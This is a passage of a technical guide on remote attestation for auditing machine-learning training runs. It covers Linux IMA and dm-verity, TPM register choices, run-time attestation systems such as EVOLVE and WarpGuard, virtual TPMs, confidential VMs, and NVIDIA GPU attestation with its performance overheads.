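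The additional authority certifies the link between states and properties. It might be a testing laboratory, a regulator or the manufacturer. CoRIM supports this through *endorsed values*, which are facts about a system that do not appear in its evidence. If the measured state meets the endorser's conditions, the verifier adds the property to its list of claims under the endorser's authority.

With property-based attestation, an update need not change the claim that the relying party sees. An intermediary can also check the digests and pass on only the property, so the provider need not reveal its exact software to every customer. But the relying party then has to trust the intermediary too, and can't re-examine the digests when someone discovers a new flaw.

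A certifier's statement is also only as reliable as the analysis behind it. A laboratory can check fairly easily that a kernel includes a particular fix. Showing that a training system records every input it reads is much harder, and the answer may depend on settings that the kernel's digest does not cover. Some machine learning systems instead have a measured program compute the property, such as a model's accuracy, which replaces part of the certifier's judgement with trust in that program.

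### Whether approved software is acceptable

The auditor's third premise was that the software identified by the record is acceptable. A match with a manufacturer's manifest shows only that the firmware is a genuine release, and genuine releases can have known flaws, as the BlackLotus case showed. The manufacturer may also have no reason to consider the auditor's needs. A standard Linux release that meets most customers' needs is unsuitable for this audit if it lets an administrator replace the training script halfway through the run.

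When there is no manifest, the auditor often has to accept reference values from the provider or the firm. Suppose the firm supplies the digest of an altered program as the reference value for its own training image. The quote is genuine, the log replays correctly, the digest matches, and the verifier issues an affirming result. The verifier has appraised the evidence correctly, but against a standard of "trustworthy" that the firm set in advance.

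To solve this, someone other than the firm must examine the training image and build it from source to learn which digest the reviewed code produces. Doing this separately for every customer would be very expensive. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a vendor either undergo one audit on which all its customers can rely, or publish the software it deploys and record it in a public log that nobody can rewrite without detection. The group acknowledges that such a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but the log does make it much harder for a provider to run a malicious build and later deny that it existed.

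The third premise is therefore safest when it includes a date, a purpose and the name of whoever approved the state. For example, an auditor could defend the claim that, on 3 March, the manufacturer recognised the firmware and a named laboratory had approved the training image for recording its inputs. If someone finds a flaw in the image in April, that claim remains true, but the auditor may no longer want to rely on the training record.

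## Measuring machine learning software after boot

The firmware profile's rules end when the operating system takes over, and most of a training job loads after that. On the rented server, the Linux kernel loads a GPU driver and starts a container, a package of programs and libraries that runs isolated from the rest of the system. Inside the container, a Python interpreter loads PyTorch (a machine learning library), the training script, a settings file, the published weights and the data. The auditor's fourth premise is that the recorded software measured this workload and the workload ran as measured.

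According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), cloud tenants often receive guarantees about the platform and the state at launch, but can see little or nothing of the code that then runs in their virtual machine. A firm that rents a whole server can gather more evidence about running code because it controls the operating system.

### The Integrity Measurement Architecture

Linux can continue the chain of measurements itself with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which is part of the kernel. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes the process:

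1. A program opens or runs a file, and IMA checks whether a rule in its policy applies.
2. If one does, IMA hashes the file's contents.
3. IMA adds an entry with the hash and the file's path to its own event log, then extends a PCR, normally PCR 10, with a hash of that entry.

The first entry in IMA's log is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the log to the start-up record. IMA caches the hashes it has recorded, so reopening an unchanged file adds no new entry. A separate feature, IMA-Appraisal, works more like Secure Boot and denies access to files with a wrong hash or signature.

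IMA may still be adding entries while the TPM signs a quote. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, IMA always writes the log entry before it extends the PCR, so the log has every entry the quote covers and may have extra ones. The verifier replays the log until the result matches the quote and discards the remaining entries.

The IMA log is also much longer than the firmware log, which might have 50 events. An IMA log has about 5,000 after boot and can grow to 100,000, or about 30 megabytes at 300 bytes per entry. The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes how to remove old entries from the kernel's list on a long-running machine. The firm has to keep the removed entries because the auditor needs them to replay PCR 10 unless an earlier check already covered them.

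Hashing so many files adds little overhead. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* reports no noticeable slowdown when compiling a Linux kernel as root with IMA measuring every file that root read.

The auditor should check how the kernel extends a SHA-256 bank. Some kernels hash the log entry with SHA-256, but others take its 20-byte SHA-1 hash and add 12 zero bytes. Replay works either way, but with the padded hash the log is only as secure as SHA-1, even though the quote lists a SHA-256 bank.

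### What the policy misses

A kernel started without an IMA policy option has no measurement rules. The most common built-in policy, "tcb", measures programs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware and any file that root opens for reading. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* advises against measuring everything, since frequently changing files slow the machine down and have no approved hashes.

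How much the tcb policy records of a Python job depends on how the code reaches the interpreter.

| How the code or data arrives | What IMA records |
|---|---|
| `./train.py` | The script and the interpreter |
| `python train.py`, run by root | The interpreter, and the script as a file that root read |
| `python train.py`, run by another user | The interpreter only |
| `python -c`, followed by code typed on the command line | The interpreter only |
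| A file in a memory-based filesystem (tmpfs) | Nothing |
| Bytes received over the network and kept in memory | Nothing |

In a 2025 message to the Linux integrity mailing list, Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois called the script problem essentially one of distinguishing code from data. The kernel can detect that Python has opened a file, but not whether Python will execute it. Linux 6.14 added a check that interpreters can use before running a file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) explains that the check reports whether the kernel would allow the file to run, and that IMA can measure the file at that point. Administrators can also set a flag that instructs interpreters to refuse typed-in code.

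This works only if the interpreter requests the check. In *Adding support for Linux IMA*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one commenter doubted that the standard Python interpreter would include such checks, because users would expect them to be complete and the project lacks the staff to promise that. The commenter suggested building a custom interpreter that uses Python's audit hooks, which call a chosen function when sensitive operations occur. An approved training image could include such an interpreter.

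An IMA policy can exclude containers. A sample policy from Kairos, a project for building Linux systems, skips the filesystem that containers commonly use, with the comment that "we almost always want to ignore them". On the rented server, that line would leave the whole training job out of the record. *PDRIMA* (2025) lists extensions of IMA that give containers separate logs and PCRs, or measure text files IMA would skip, but they all depend on a correct kernel.

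An administrator can also weaken the rules after boot. If the machine loaded no custom policy at start-up, the first one an administrator loads later replaces the built-in policy. The new rules can be entered as lines of text, which leaves no policy file to hash. The auditor should require a kernel that accepts only signed policies.

Kexec causes a similar problem by starting a new kernel without restarting the hardware. The TPM doesn't restart either, so the kernel can change between two quotes that have the same reset counter. IMA has rules for measuring the new kernel and its command line, but the tcb policy does not include them. The auditor should require either these rules or a system with kexec disabled.

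Even with a complete policy, IMA logs unchanged contents only once per boot, so an entry for `train.py` doesn't show how often the script ran, when it last ran or with which options. Wang pointed out that if a server updates a vulnerable program and someone later runs the old version again, the log gets no new entry. The log entry, the PCR values and a quote together prove only that a trusted kernel hashed the file at some point since boot. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore claims too much when it states that they prove the digest of a proprietary script running on an IMA-measured host.

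The auditor would need a different kind of record for network input. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, a kernel module that records how information moves between processes, files and network connections. Its records could show that the training process read file F and also received packets from another machine. CamFlow doesn't record what happens inside a process, so a verifier has to assume that any input may have influenced what the process wrote later. That cautious assumption is appropriate for checking the claim that the firm trained on nothing else, which IMA can't support. Pasquier and colleagues suggest using IMA and a TPM to attest the capture software itself. The main drawback is the volume of data, which they reduce by recording only what is needed to answer a given question.

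### Verified system images

The firm could instead build the whole software stack into one read-only disk image before the server starts. The image would contain the operating system, GPU driver, container, Python libraries and training script. The firm would protect it with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a disk against a single hash.

dm-verity divides the image into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until only one *root hash* is left. Whenever the kernel reads a block from the disk, it checks the block against the root hash. One block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, so a 40-gigabyte image, with about 10 million blocks, needs four levels of hash blocks. The kernel can then check any data block by computing at most five hashes.

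The root hash is often part of the kernel's command line, which recent versions of systemd measure into PCR 11 or 12. The auditor then needs one reference value for the software stack instead of thousands.

| | IMA | Verified image |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Files that match the policy, once a program uses them | Every file in the image, used or not |
| Python scripts and modules | Depends on how Python loads them | Always included |
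| A file altered on disk | A new log entry, if the policy covers the file | The read fails |
| A one-line change to the script | One new reference value | A new image and root hash |

The image is the better choice for the auditor because training software rarely needs to change during a run. But the root hash doesn't show which of the image's programs ran. If the image contains two training scripts, the PCRs are the same whichever one the firm starts. Code could also enter through the network or through the writable storage that a training job needs for its results. The image should therefore block execution from writable storage, start the one approved script automatically and allow no logins. IMA is still useful for recording files that come from outside the image, such as settings. Hashes of the dataset and weights need separate treatment.

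### Where to record the training container

If the container is not in the image, some program has to record the container's hash when the job starts. The register that the program uses affects what the auditor can conclude.

| Place | Can ordinary software erase the record? | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs 0–7 | No | Never a good choice, because it changes values reserved for firmware |
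| PCR 10, through IMA | No | The policy covers the container's files, and the auditor gets the full log |
| Another PCR from 8 to 15 | No | A measured launcher always records the container before starting it |
| PCR 23 | Yes | Only the measured launcher can send commands to the TPM |
| Extendable non-volatile index | By deleting the index | Only the launcher can extend it, and the firm can't delete it |

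If the launcher records jobs in PCR 23, the firm can hide one by resetting the register, although the label "Application Support" in the table in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* makes PCR 23 look suitable. The toy register from earlier, x' = (7x + 3d + 1) mod 101, shows how. Suppose the approved container has digest 10 and an altered one has digest 8. The firm runs the altered container and then the approved one, and the launcher records both. In PCR 14, the value goes from 0 to 25 and then to 4. The auditor expected 31, the value for the approved container alone, and asks for an explanation. In PCR 23, the firm can reset the register to 0 after the first job, so the second job leaves the 31 that the auditor expects.

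The record can be false even if nobody can reset the register. The firm could start the altered container without the launcher and extend PCR 14 with 10 by hand, which also gives 31. The auditor needs evidence, such as the image's root hash, that the server ran a launcher that measures every container and that nobody could start a container without it. If the launcher also has exclusive access to the TPM, PCR 23 becomes acceptable and even convenient, because the launcher can reset it between jobs so that each job produces a predictable value.

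When choosing among PCRs 8 to 15, the firm should avoid those its Linux distribution already uses. An IMA policy option can send chosen measurements to another PCR but keep them in the same log, so the auditor doesn't have to replay a separate log for the container.

The TPM Library also provides *non-volatile indexes*, named slots in the TPM's permanent storage. One type, like a PCR, can change only through an extend operation, but it keeps its value through a restart, so it is suitable for a history of every job on a server. It can have its own access policy, such as one that allows extension only while PCR 11 holds an approved value.

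A quote does not cover these indexes. The TPM signs their contents with a different command, so the auditor has to request both statements with the same nonce and check that the same key signed them. Whoever controls the TPM's owner authorization can normally delete an index and replace it with an empty one, and a firm that rents a whole server may well have that authorization. The server's firmware can create an index that the owner can't delete, but the cloud provider would have to arrange this in advance.

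*Arca* (2026) uses the field for caller-supplied data in an AMD processor's signed report instead of registers. The field can hold a hash of the application's public key and the container's identifier. Like the requester's data in a quote, the field is only as reliable as the software that fills it, so this method also needs a trustworthy launcher.

### Files that change after measurement

A file can change between the moment IMA hashes it and the moment a program reads it. IMA flags this risk as a violation when a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, or opens a file for writing while another is still reading it. IMA then adds a log entry with a hash of all zeros and extends the PCR with all ones.

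A violation doesn't prove an attack. Even searching the system's audit log causes a violation, because the logging service has the file open for writing. The auditor could ignore a violation on the log but should reject a run with a violation on the training script.

IMA's check had a gap for scripts in 2025. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting interpreters block changes to a script while they read it. In the discussion that followed, Roberto Sassu, a developer familiar with IMA, described an order of events that IMA would miss:

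1. The attacker opens the script for writing and keeps it open.
2. The interpreter asks the kernel to check the script, and IMA hashes the approved contents.
3. The attacker changes the script.
4. The interpreter reads and runs the altered version.

At the second step, IMA did not check for existing writers, because it relied on the kernel to block writes to a program while it runs. The kernel does not block writes to a script that an interpreter only reads. The quote and log would therefore match the approved script. Sassu thought adding the missing check should be enough for measurement. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, rejected Salaün's proposal, partly because a way to make arbitrary files unwritable could break other software.

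Aleksa Sarai of the Linux company SUSE noted in the same thread that users who really need this protection would probably use dm-verity, or fs-verity, which does the same for single files. Both make the files read-only, so the third step fails.

A disk could also return the approved script when IMA hashes it and a different one when Python reads it later, even if no one on the server has altered the file. This matters if the cloud provider supplies the disk over a network. IMA hashes the file only at first access, but dm-verity checks each block whenever the kernel reads it from the disk, so dm-verity would reject the substitute.

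### Programs subverted while they run

None of these measures helps if an attacker takes over an approved program in memory. IMA's documentation puts changes to memory after a file's first access out of scope. Machine learning software offers many ways to carry out such an attack, including known vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. The firm could hide code in a weights file or exploit a bug with a malformed data file. The log would still contain correct hashes for the interpreter, the libraries and the script, even though the process did something else.

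*Proof of execution* is meant to close this gap by providing evidence that a specific operation ran when the verifier requested it and that nothing else modified the output. Researchers developed it mainly for small embedded chips, some with special hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) brought it to servers with a system called EVOLVE. EVOLVE runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host.

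In their scenario, a company offers several models, and a customer wants to know that the requested model, not a smaller and cheaper one, produced the answer. Each model and its code form one *operation*. An attacker controls the host and may also exploit a bug in the machine learning program to corrupt memory or redirect execution.

EVOLVE first adds a compiler step that finds every instruction that writes to memory outside the stack (the area for a function's local variables) and replaces it with a call to a monitor. The step does the same for indirect calls, where the program selects the function to call at run time. It leaves direct calls and writes to local variables unchanged because their targets are known to be harmless. The developer needs the source code to recompile the program but doesn't have to edit it.

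The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the processor's attestation covers it. A request then goes as follows:

1. The monitor stores the customer's input in a protected area and marks the requested operation as the only one allowed to write the output. Library code that several models share counts as part of that operation until it finishes.
2. For each write, the monitor checks the destination and the location of the code that asked for it. It blocks writes to the input, to its own memory and to its status flags. It also blocks writes to the output from any other operation.
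3. For each indirect call, it checks the target. It blocks calls into its own internal functions. It lets a call to another operation go ahead but records the violation.
4. When the operation returns, the monitor puts the input, output and flags into the processor's attestation report.

The customer accepts the output only if all four flags equal 1.

| Flag | Initial value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
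| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the requested operation starts |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the operation returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | Becomes 0 after a forbidden write |
| Indirect calls | 1 | Becomes 0 after a forbidden call |

Chantasantitam and colleagues proved that the functions making these decisions meet their specifications. For example, they proved that an address check accepts exactly the addresses inside a given range. The proofs do not cover the rest of the monitor or the compiler step.

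The proof also does not show that the model ran correctly, because the forbidden writes do not include writes to the model's own weights. If a bug let the requested operation overwrite its weights and then compute an answer from them, all four flags could still equal 1, unless something else, such as read-only memory, protected the weights.

### EVOLVE's costs and its distance from large models

The prototype uses TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and adds 10.9 kilobytes to the virtual firmware. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested small and large versions of decision trees and simple neural networks on five public datasets. The largest of the 20 models took up 29 megabytes.

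With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. These figures include the time to produce the attestation report, which is the same with or without EVOLVE. Running the model alone took up to 6.95 times as long for one of the networks. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so models that compute a lot between writes slow down least. The absolute delays were small, at most 1.9 milliseconds per request.

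A language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, about 480 times as much as the largest model in the test. Training also involves far more writes than answering a request. If one processor core updated each weight with a separate monitored write, the monitor alone would add 3,500 seconds, nearly an hour, to every training step. Several cores, and instructions that write many values at once, would greatly reduce this delay, but a training run can need thousands of steps.

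EVOLVE's lack of GPU support is a bigger obstacle than its speed. The prototype runs the program directly on the virtual firmware, without the operating system kernel that NVIDIA's GPU drivers need. EVOLVE also can't track writes on the GPU, where nearly all the work of training a large model takes place. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work and evaluate only inference (running a finished model), so the firm can't yet use EVOLVE to support a claim about how it fine-tuned its model.

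### WarpGuard and the GPU

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) applies control-flow attestation directly to the GPU. The machine records the path a program takes through its code, and a verifier compares that path with a map of permitted ones. A jump from the end of one function into an unrelated one would show up as a step that is not on the map.

GPU programs need this protection too. Earlier research by Guo and colleagues showed that a malformed input can overwrite a return address in GPU memory and redirect the program. WarpGuard's design covers that attack and four others: hijacking the program on the main processor, altering a GPU program before it loads, substituting a different approved GPU program, and changing how many threads run it. Checking each processor separately would miss the last two, because both processors appear to behave normally. WarpGuard therefore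 records which line of the main program started each GPU program, and with what settings, so that a verifier can check these against a list of permitted combinations.

A GPU runs thousands of threads, too many to record individually. NVIDIA GPUs run them in groups of 32, called warps. The active threads in a warp execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard records one 16-byte entry for the whole warp, or separate entries when its threads take different branches.

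Lindenmeier and colleagues built a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. The prototype detected a version of the return-address attack. They argued from the design that WarpGuard would detect the other GPU-side attacks but did not test this. The prototype collects traces from the main processor without checking them, and a person has to compare the GPU launches with the permitted list. It identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash that isn't designed to resist deliberate collisions, so a production version would need a cryptographic hash.

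Recording every block of GPU code reduced throughput on eight image-processing models by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only function entries reduced it by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. If the lower range applied to the firm's 72-hour training run, the run would take 6 to 21 days. Most of the slowdown comes from the tools that insert the recording code while the program runs, and GPUs have no publicly available tracing hardware that could replace them.

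WarpGuard also relies on the operating system, the GPU drivers and the software that collects the traces, all of which a firm with administrator rights could alter. It cannot check GPU code that PyTorch generates during a run, because no map of that code exists beforehand. An attacker who controls a GPU program might erase its traces from GPU memory before the CPU collects them.

The auditor of a GPU training job therefore has to make run-time attacks harder instead of relying on evidence that none took place. The approved image can exclude debugging tools and accept weights only in formats that can't contain code. A reviewer can also test the programs that parse the firm's data files, since the firm chooses those files and a bug in one of the programs would give it a way into an otherwise closed system.

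## Virtual TPMs, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, not a whole server. A hypervisor, the software that shares one physical server among several virtual machines, stands between the customer and the TPM on the motherboard. The customer's operating system therefore normally uses a virtual TPM, a program that accepts the same commands as a physical TPM and returns quotes in the same format. One exception is Lambda, a GPU cloud that gives customers of its bare-metal instances access to the physical TPM with no hypervisor in between. On those instances, the auditor can use the exchange described earlier without changes. If the firm in the example rents a virtual machine instead, the auditor has to find out who could tamper with the virtual TPM.

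### Who controls a virtual TPM

The cloud provider most commonly runs the virtual TPM on the host, next to the hypervisor, and issues the endorsement key's certificate. Because this is an unprotected software TPM, whoever controls the host, in this case the provider, can read its keys and change its PCRs.

The provider can also copy the virtual machine together with its TPM and restore the copy later, which defeats the check on the reset counter. Suppose the counter is 41 in the auditor's first quote. The provider saves a copy, runs different software for two days, restores the copy and moves the clock forward. The second quote also shows 41, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the approved system ran throughout.

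A virtual TPM run by the provider is still good evidence when the dishonest party is the firm. The firm may have administrator rights inside the virtual machine, but not on the host. The provider also knows which virtual TPM belongs to which virtual machine, so it can give the auditor the right endorsement key. An auditor willing to rely on the provider's inventory has little reason to reject its virtual TPM.

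An auditor who does not trust the provider needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The processor encrypts a CVM's memory with keys that the host software never has. If the virtual TPM runs inside that memory, the provider cannot read the TPM's keys. No TPM maker has certified such a TPM, and some designs create a new endorsement key at every start, so the auditor relies on a report signed by the processor rather than a TPM maker's certificate.

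| Type of TPM | Who could forge its record with software alone | What vouches for the endorsement key |
|---|---|---|
| Physical TPM on a rented server | Nobody, unless the TPM has a flaw | The TPM maker's certificate |
| Virtual TPM on the host | The provider | The provider's certificate |
| Virtual TPM inside a CVM | Whoever controls the measured code that runs it | The processor's signed report |

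### Launch measurements and run-time registers

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP start a CVM in similar ways. The host loads the virtual machine's initial contents into memory, and a trusted component hashes them. AMD uses a security coprocessor for this, while Intel uses the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode. The resulting *launch measurement* is a SHA-384 hash that nobody can change once the virtual machine is running. It normally covers the virtual firmware, the equivalent of the manufacturer's firmware on a server, but not the operating system that loads afterwards.

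TDX records later measurements in four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs). They work like PCRs 0 to 15 and reset to zero only when the virtual machine restarts. Because there are only four, several PCRs have to share one RTMR. The UEFI standard assigns PCRs to RTMRs as follows:

| PCR | Where TDX records the same events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Launch measurement |
| 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 |
| 2–6 | RTMR 1 |
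| 8–15 | RTMR 2 |
| No counterpart | RTMR 3, free for other uses |

Sharing a register makes its final value harder to interpret. A change in the boot order and a change in the Secure Boot policy both alter RTMR 0, so the verifier has to replay the event log to tell them apart. But replaying the log also lets the verifier confirm the order of events that would have gone into different PCRs. In the toy register used earlier, x' = (7x + 3d + 1) mod 101, suppose a driver has digest 10 and a loader has digest 20. Separate registers end at 31 and 61 whichever event came first, while a shared register ends at 76 if the driver came first and at 54 if the loader did.

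SEV-SNP has no run-time registers, but its launch measurement can cover more than the firmware. The host can place hashes of the kernel, its initial files and its command line in the memory that the coprocessor measures, and suitable firmware will start only what matches them. If the command line contains the root hash of a verified disk image, one launch measurement covers the whole software stack. To record files as they load, a firm can use a virtual TPM. It may need one on Intel too, because Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture was written to extend PCRs.

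The auditor still needs a reference value for the launch measurement. According to *Confidential Compute*, the documentation from Verda, a cloud provider that rents out CVMs, customers can recompute the measurement, including the exact build of the virtual firmware. This is better than a bare hash from the provider, but somebody still has to review the firmware.

### How the processor signs its report

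*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a TDX virtual machine gets a signed report, which Intel also calls a quote. The virtual machine requests a report on its state from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, a protected program on the same server but outside the virtual machine. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which Intel's certificates link to a genuine processor. On AMD processors, the security coprocessor signs the report itself.

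AMD normally derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and the versions of the chip's security firmware. If somebody installs an older, vulnerable version, the chip has to sign with a different key, so the auditor can detect the change, which an ordinary TPM endorsement key would not reveal.

Both kinds of report include the launch measurement, the firmware's security version and 64 bytes that the requester chooses. They also show whether the virtual machine allows debugging. If it does, the auditor should reject the report, because a debugger on the host can read or change the memory that is supposed to be protected.

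The 64 bytes make it possible to tie a virtual TPM's key to the report:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the virtual TPM creates an endorsement key. The code that does this is part of the launch measurement.
2. The auditor sends a nonce. The virtual TPM puts this value into the requester's field:

   report_data = SHA-512(nonce || EK_public)

3. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement and this hash.
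4. The auditor checks the signature, looks up the launch measurement among the reference values and recomputes the hash from the endorsement key the server sent.
5. The auditor enrols an attestation key under that endorsement key, and from then on requests ordinary TPM quotes.

The approach works only if the operating system inside the virtual machine cannot control the virtual TPM. Otherwise the firm's administrator could rewrite the PCRs, or make an endorsement key in ordinary software and request a processor report that contains its hash. SEV-SNP prevents both with four privilege levels inside the virtual machine. The virtual TPM runs at level 0 and the operating system at a less privileged level. Each report includes a privilege level, and software cannot request a report for a more privileged level than its own. The auditor therefore has to check that the report containing the endorsement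 key's hash is for level 0.

### What a confidential virtual machine adds to a TPM

A TPM protects its record of the software but not the software itself. A hypervisor can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, or replace the training script there after the kernel has hashed it, without changing any PCR. According to Verda, a hypervisor can schedule or terminate a CVM but cannot read its memory or registers. With a CVM, the auditor therefore relies on the processor's maker instead of the provider. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a malicious host may still infer or influence what happens inside a CVM through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses. Someone with physical access to the server has further ways to attack it.

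This protection guards against the host, though, and the auditor is checking the tenant. The firm's administrators work inside the encrypted memory and can change the training program as easily as on an ordinary server. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, whose administrator can open a command session inside a running CVM and act as root. Their system therefore adds a kernel module that measures the machine learning application, and it releases decryption keys only to an application that passes attestation. It also disables memory dumps so that the administrator can't copy the keys.

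The auditor therefore still needs the reviewed image, the launcher and the ban on logins described earlier. A CVM also doesn't replace a TPM's permanent storage, its counters or its ability to release a secret only in an approved state. A virtual TPM can provide these, but if it keeps its state on the provider's disk, the provider may be able to restore an old copy unless the design prevents it.

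### Why the host's TPM says little about the GPU

The main processor loads the GPU driver, so measured boot or the Integrity Measurement Architecture can record the driver's hash. The driver then sends programs to the GPU, which runs them in its own memory and updates the weights there at every training step. A GPU might carry out millions of operations in a 72-hour run without changing any PCR.

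A CVM doesn't solve this alone, because an ordinary GPU cannot read the CVM's encrypted memory. The driver has to copy the weights and training data to memory where the host could read or alter them. NVIDIA addressed this with its Hopper GPUs, which extended the trust boundary beyond the CPU, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains.

In confidential mode, the driver inside the CVM and the GPU agree on a secret key through SPDM, which server firmware can also use to query devices at start-up. The driver encrypts data with that key and places it in a *bounce buffer*, memory outside the CVM's protection that the GPU can read. The host can see the buffer but cannot decrypt the data, and the encryption method also makes any alteration detectable.

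### How a GPU proves its identity and firmware

The evidence starts with a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither software nor firmware can read it. Schambach and colleagues describe the rest of the process for Hopper GPUs:

1. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its own start-up. It signs the public half with the identity key in the device.
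2. Software in the CVM sends the GPU a nonce.
3. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and its measurements, along with its certificates.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. The report identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed manifests for these versions.
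6. The verifier compares every measurement in the report with the manifests.

If they all match, the auditor knows that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product running firmware that NVIDIA approved. The verifier should also check that the GPU is in confidential mode with debugging off. NVIDIA made the device, wrote its firmware, published the reference values and runs the revocation service, so another company could assess the GPU independently only by reviewing NVIDIA's design.

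The report does not list the programs that the GPU ran or the data they used, so the auditor has to infer these from the software in the CVM. Only software with the session key can send work to the GPU, and that key never leaves the CVM. If the measured image runs one approved training program and keeps everyone else out, the GPU's work came from that program, unless somebody exploited a bug in it during the run. The auditor has fewer tools for getting an independent record of the GPU's activity than on an ordinary server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that confidential mode deliberately turns off the tracing of GPU programs because the traces could leak protected data.

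### Combining the reports

The auditor now has one report from the CPU and at least one from a GPU. Verda attests the CPU and GPU independently. NVIDIA's attestation service checks a bundle containing the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements. In either case, the reports may all be valid even if the CPU and GPU didn't work together.

Suppose the firm has a CVM on machine A, which uses an ordinary GPU, and a confidential GPU in machine B. It requests a CPU report from A and a GPU report from B, and sends both to the auditor. As in the relay attack, a nonce would not reveal that the reports came from different machines, even if both contained the same nonce.

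The connection has to come from the measured software in the CVM:

1. The auditor sends a nonce.
2. The approved software opens an encrypted session with each GPU. During the key agreement, the GPU signs its part of the exchange.
3. The software requests a report from each GPU, using the auditor's nonce, and confirms that the report and the session lead to the same device certificate.
4. The software generates a key pair for signing its results and puts this value into the CPU report:

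   report_data = H(nonce || result_key || GPU_report_1 || ... || GPU_report_8)

5. The auditor verifies all nine reports and recomputes the hash.

The CPU report now commits to a particular set of GPUs, and its launch measurement and run-time registers identify the software that chose them. The auditor also needs a review of that software showing that it will not send work to any other GPU. Without that restriction, the firm could list eight acceptable GPUs and train on an unlisted ninth.

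This design doesn't prove that the GPUs were in the same case as the CPU, but the distance between them is fairly unimportant. If the firm relayed the traffic to a GPU in another building, training would be slower, but that GPU would still have to do the computation because no other device has the session key.

Schambach and colleagues use a central service to connect the GPU reports to the CVM's report. The start-up measurements cover a kernel module that requests the GPU reports from inside the CVM. The service checks these together with the CVM's report and issues a signing key, which the module uses to attest the machine learning application. This is convenient for a cloud with many machines, but the auditor has to attest the service too.

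With either method, the firm must not be able to choose the requester's data in the CPU report, for the same reason as with a TPM quote.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the overhead of confidential computing on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing, using the same disks and GPUs. The confidential runs used both a TDX virtual machine and the GPUs' confidential mode.

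The training results are the most relevant to the firm. The last column applies each slowdown to a 72-hour run.

| Training workload on eight GPUs | Step time, off | Step time, on | Increase | 72 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 82 hours |
| The same model, mostly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 89 hours |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 80 hours |

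A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. The paper's summary puts the training overhead of confidential computing at 10 to 13 per cent, excluding the 8-bit result. The omission matters little here because 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training even with confidential computing off.

The GPUs' arithmetic was almost unaffected. Training slowed because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In a test where four GPUs added up their results, a step that most large training runs repeat constantly, throughput fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper's table lists this as a 10 per cent loss, but the two figures imply 16 per cent.

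The cost of answering requests with a finished model varied much more.

| Model | GPUs | Software and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard SGLang, a program for serving models | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | SGLang, with scheduling that does not overlap copying and computing | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | SGLang with patches for confidential mode, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
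| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |

Standard SGLang copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. It performs poorly in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait for the copy. The patches move the copying to a separate worker, which removes nearly all the delay.

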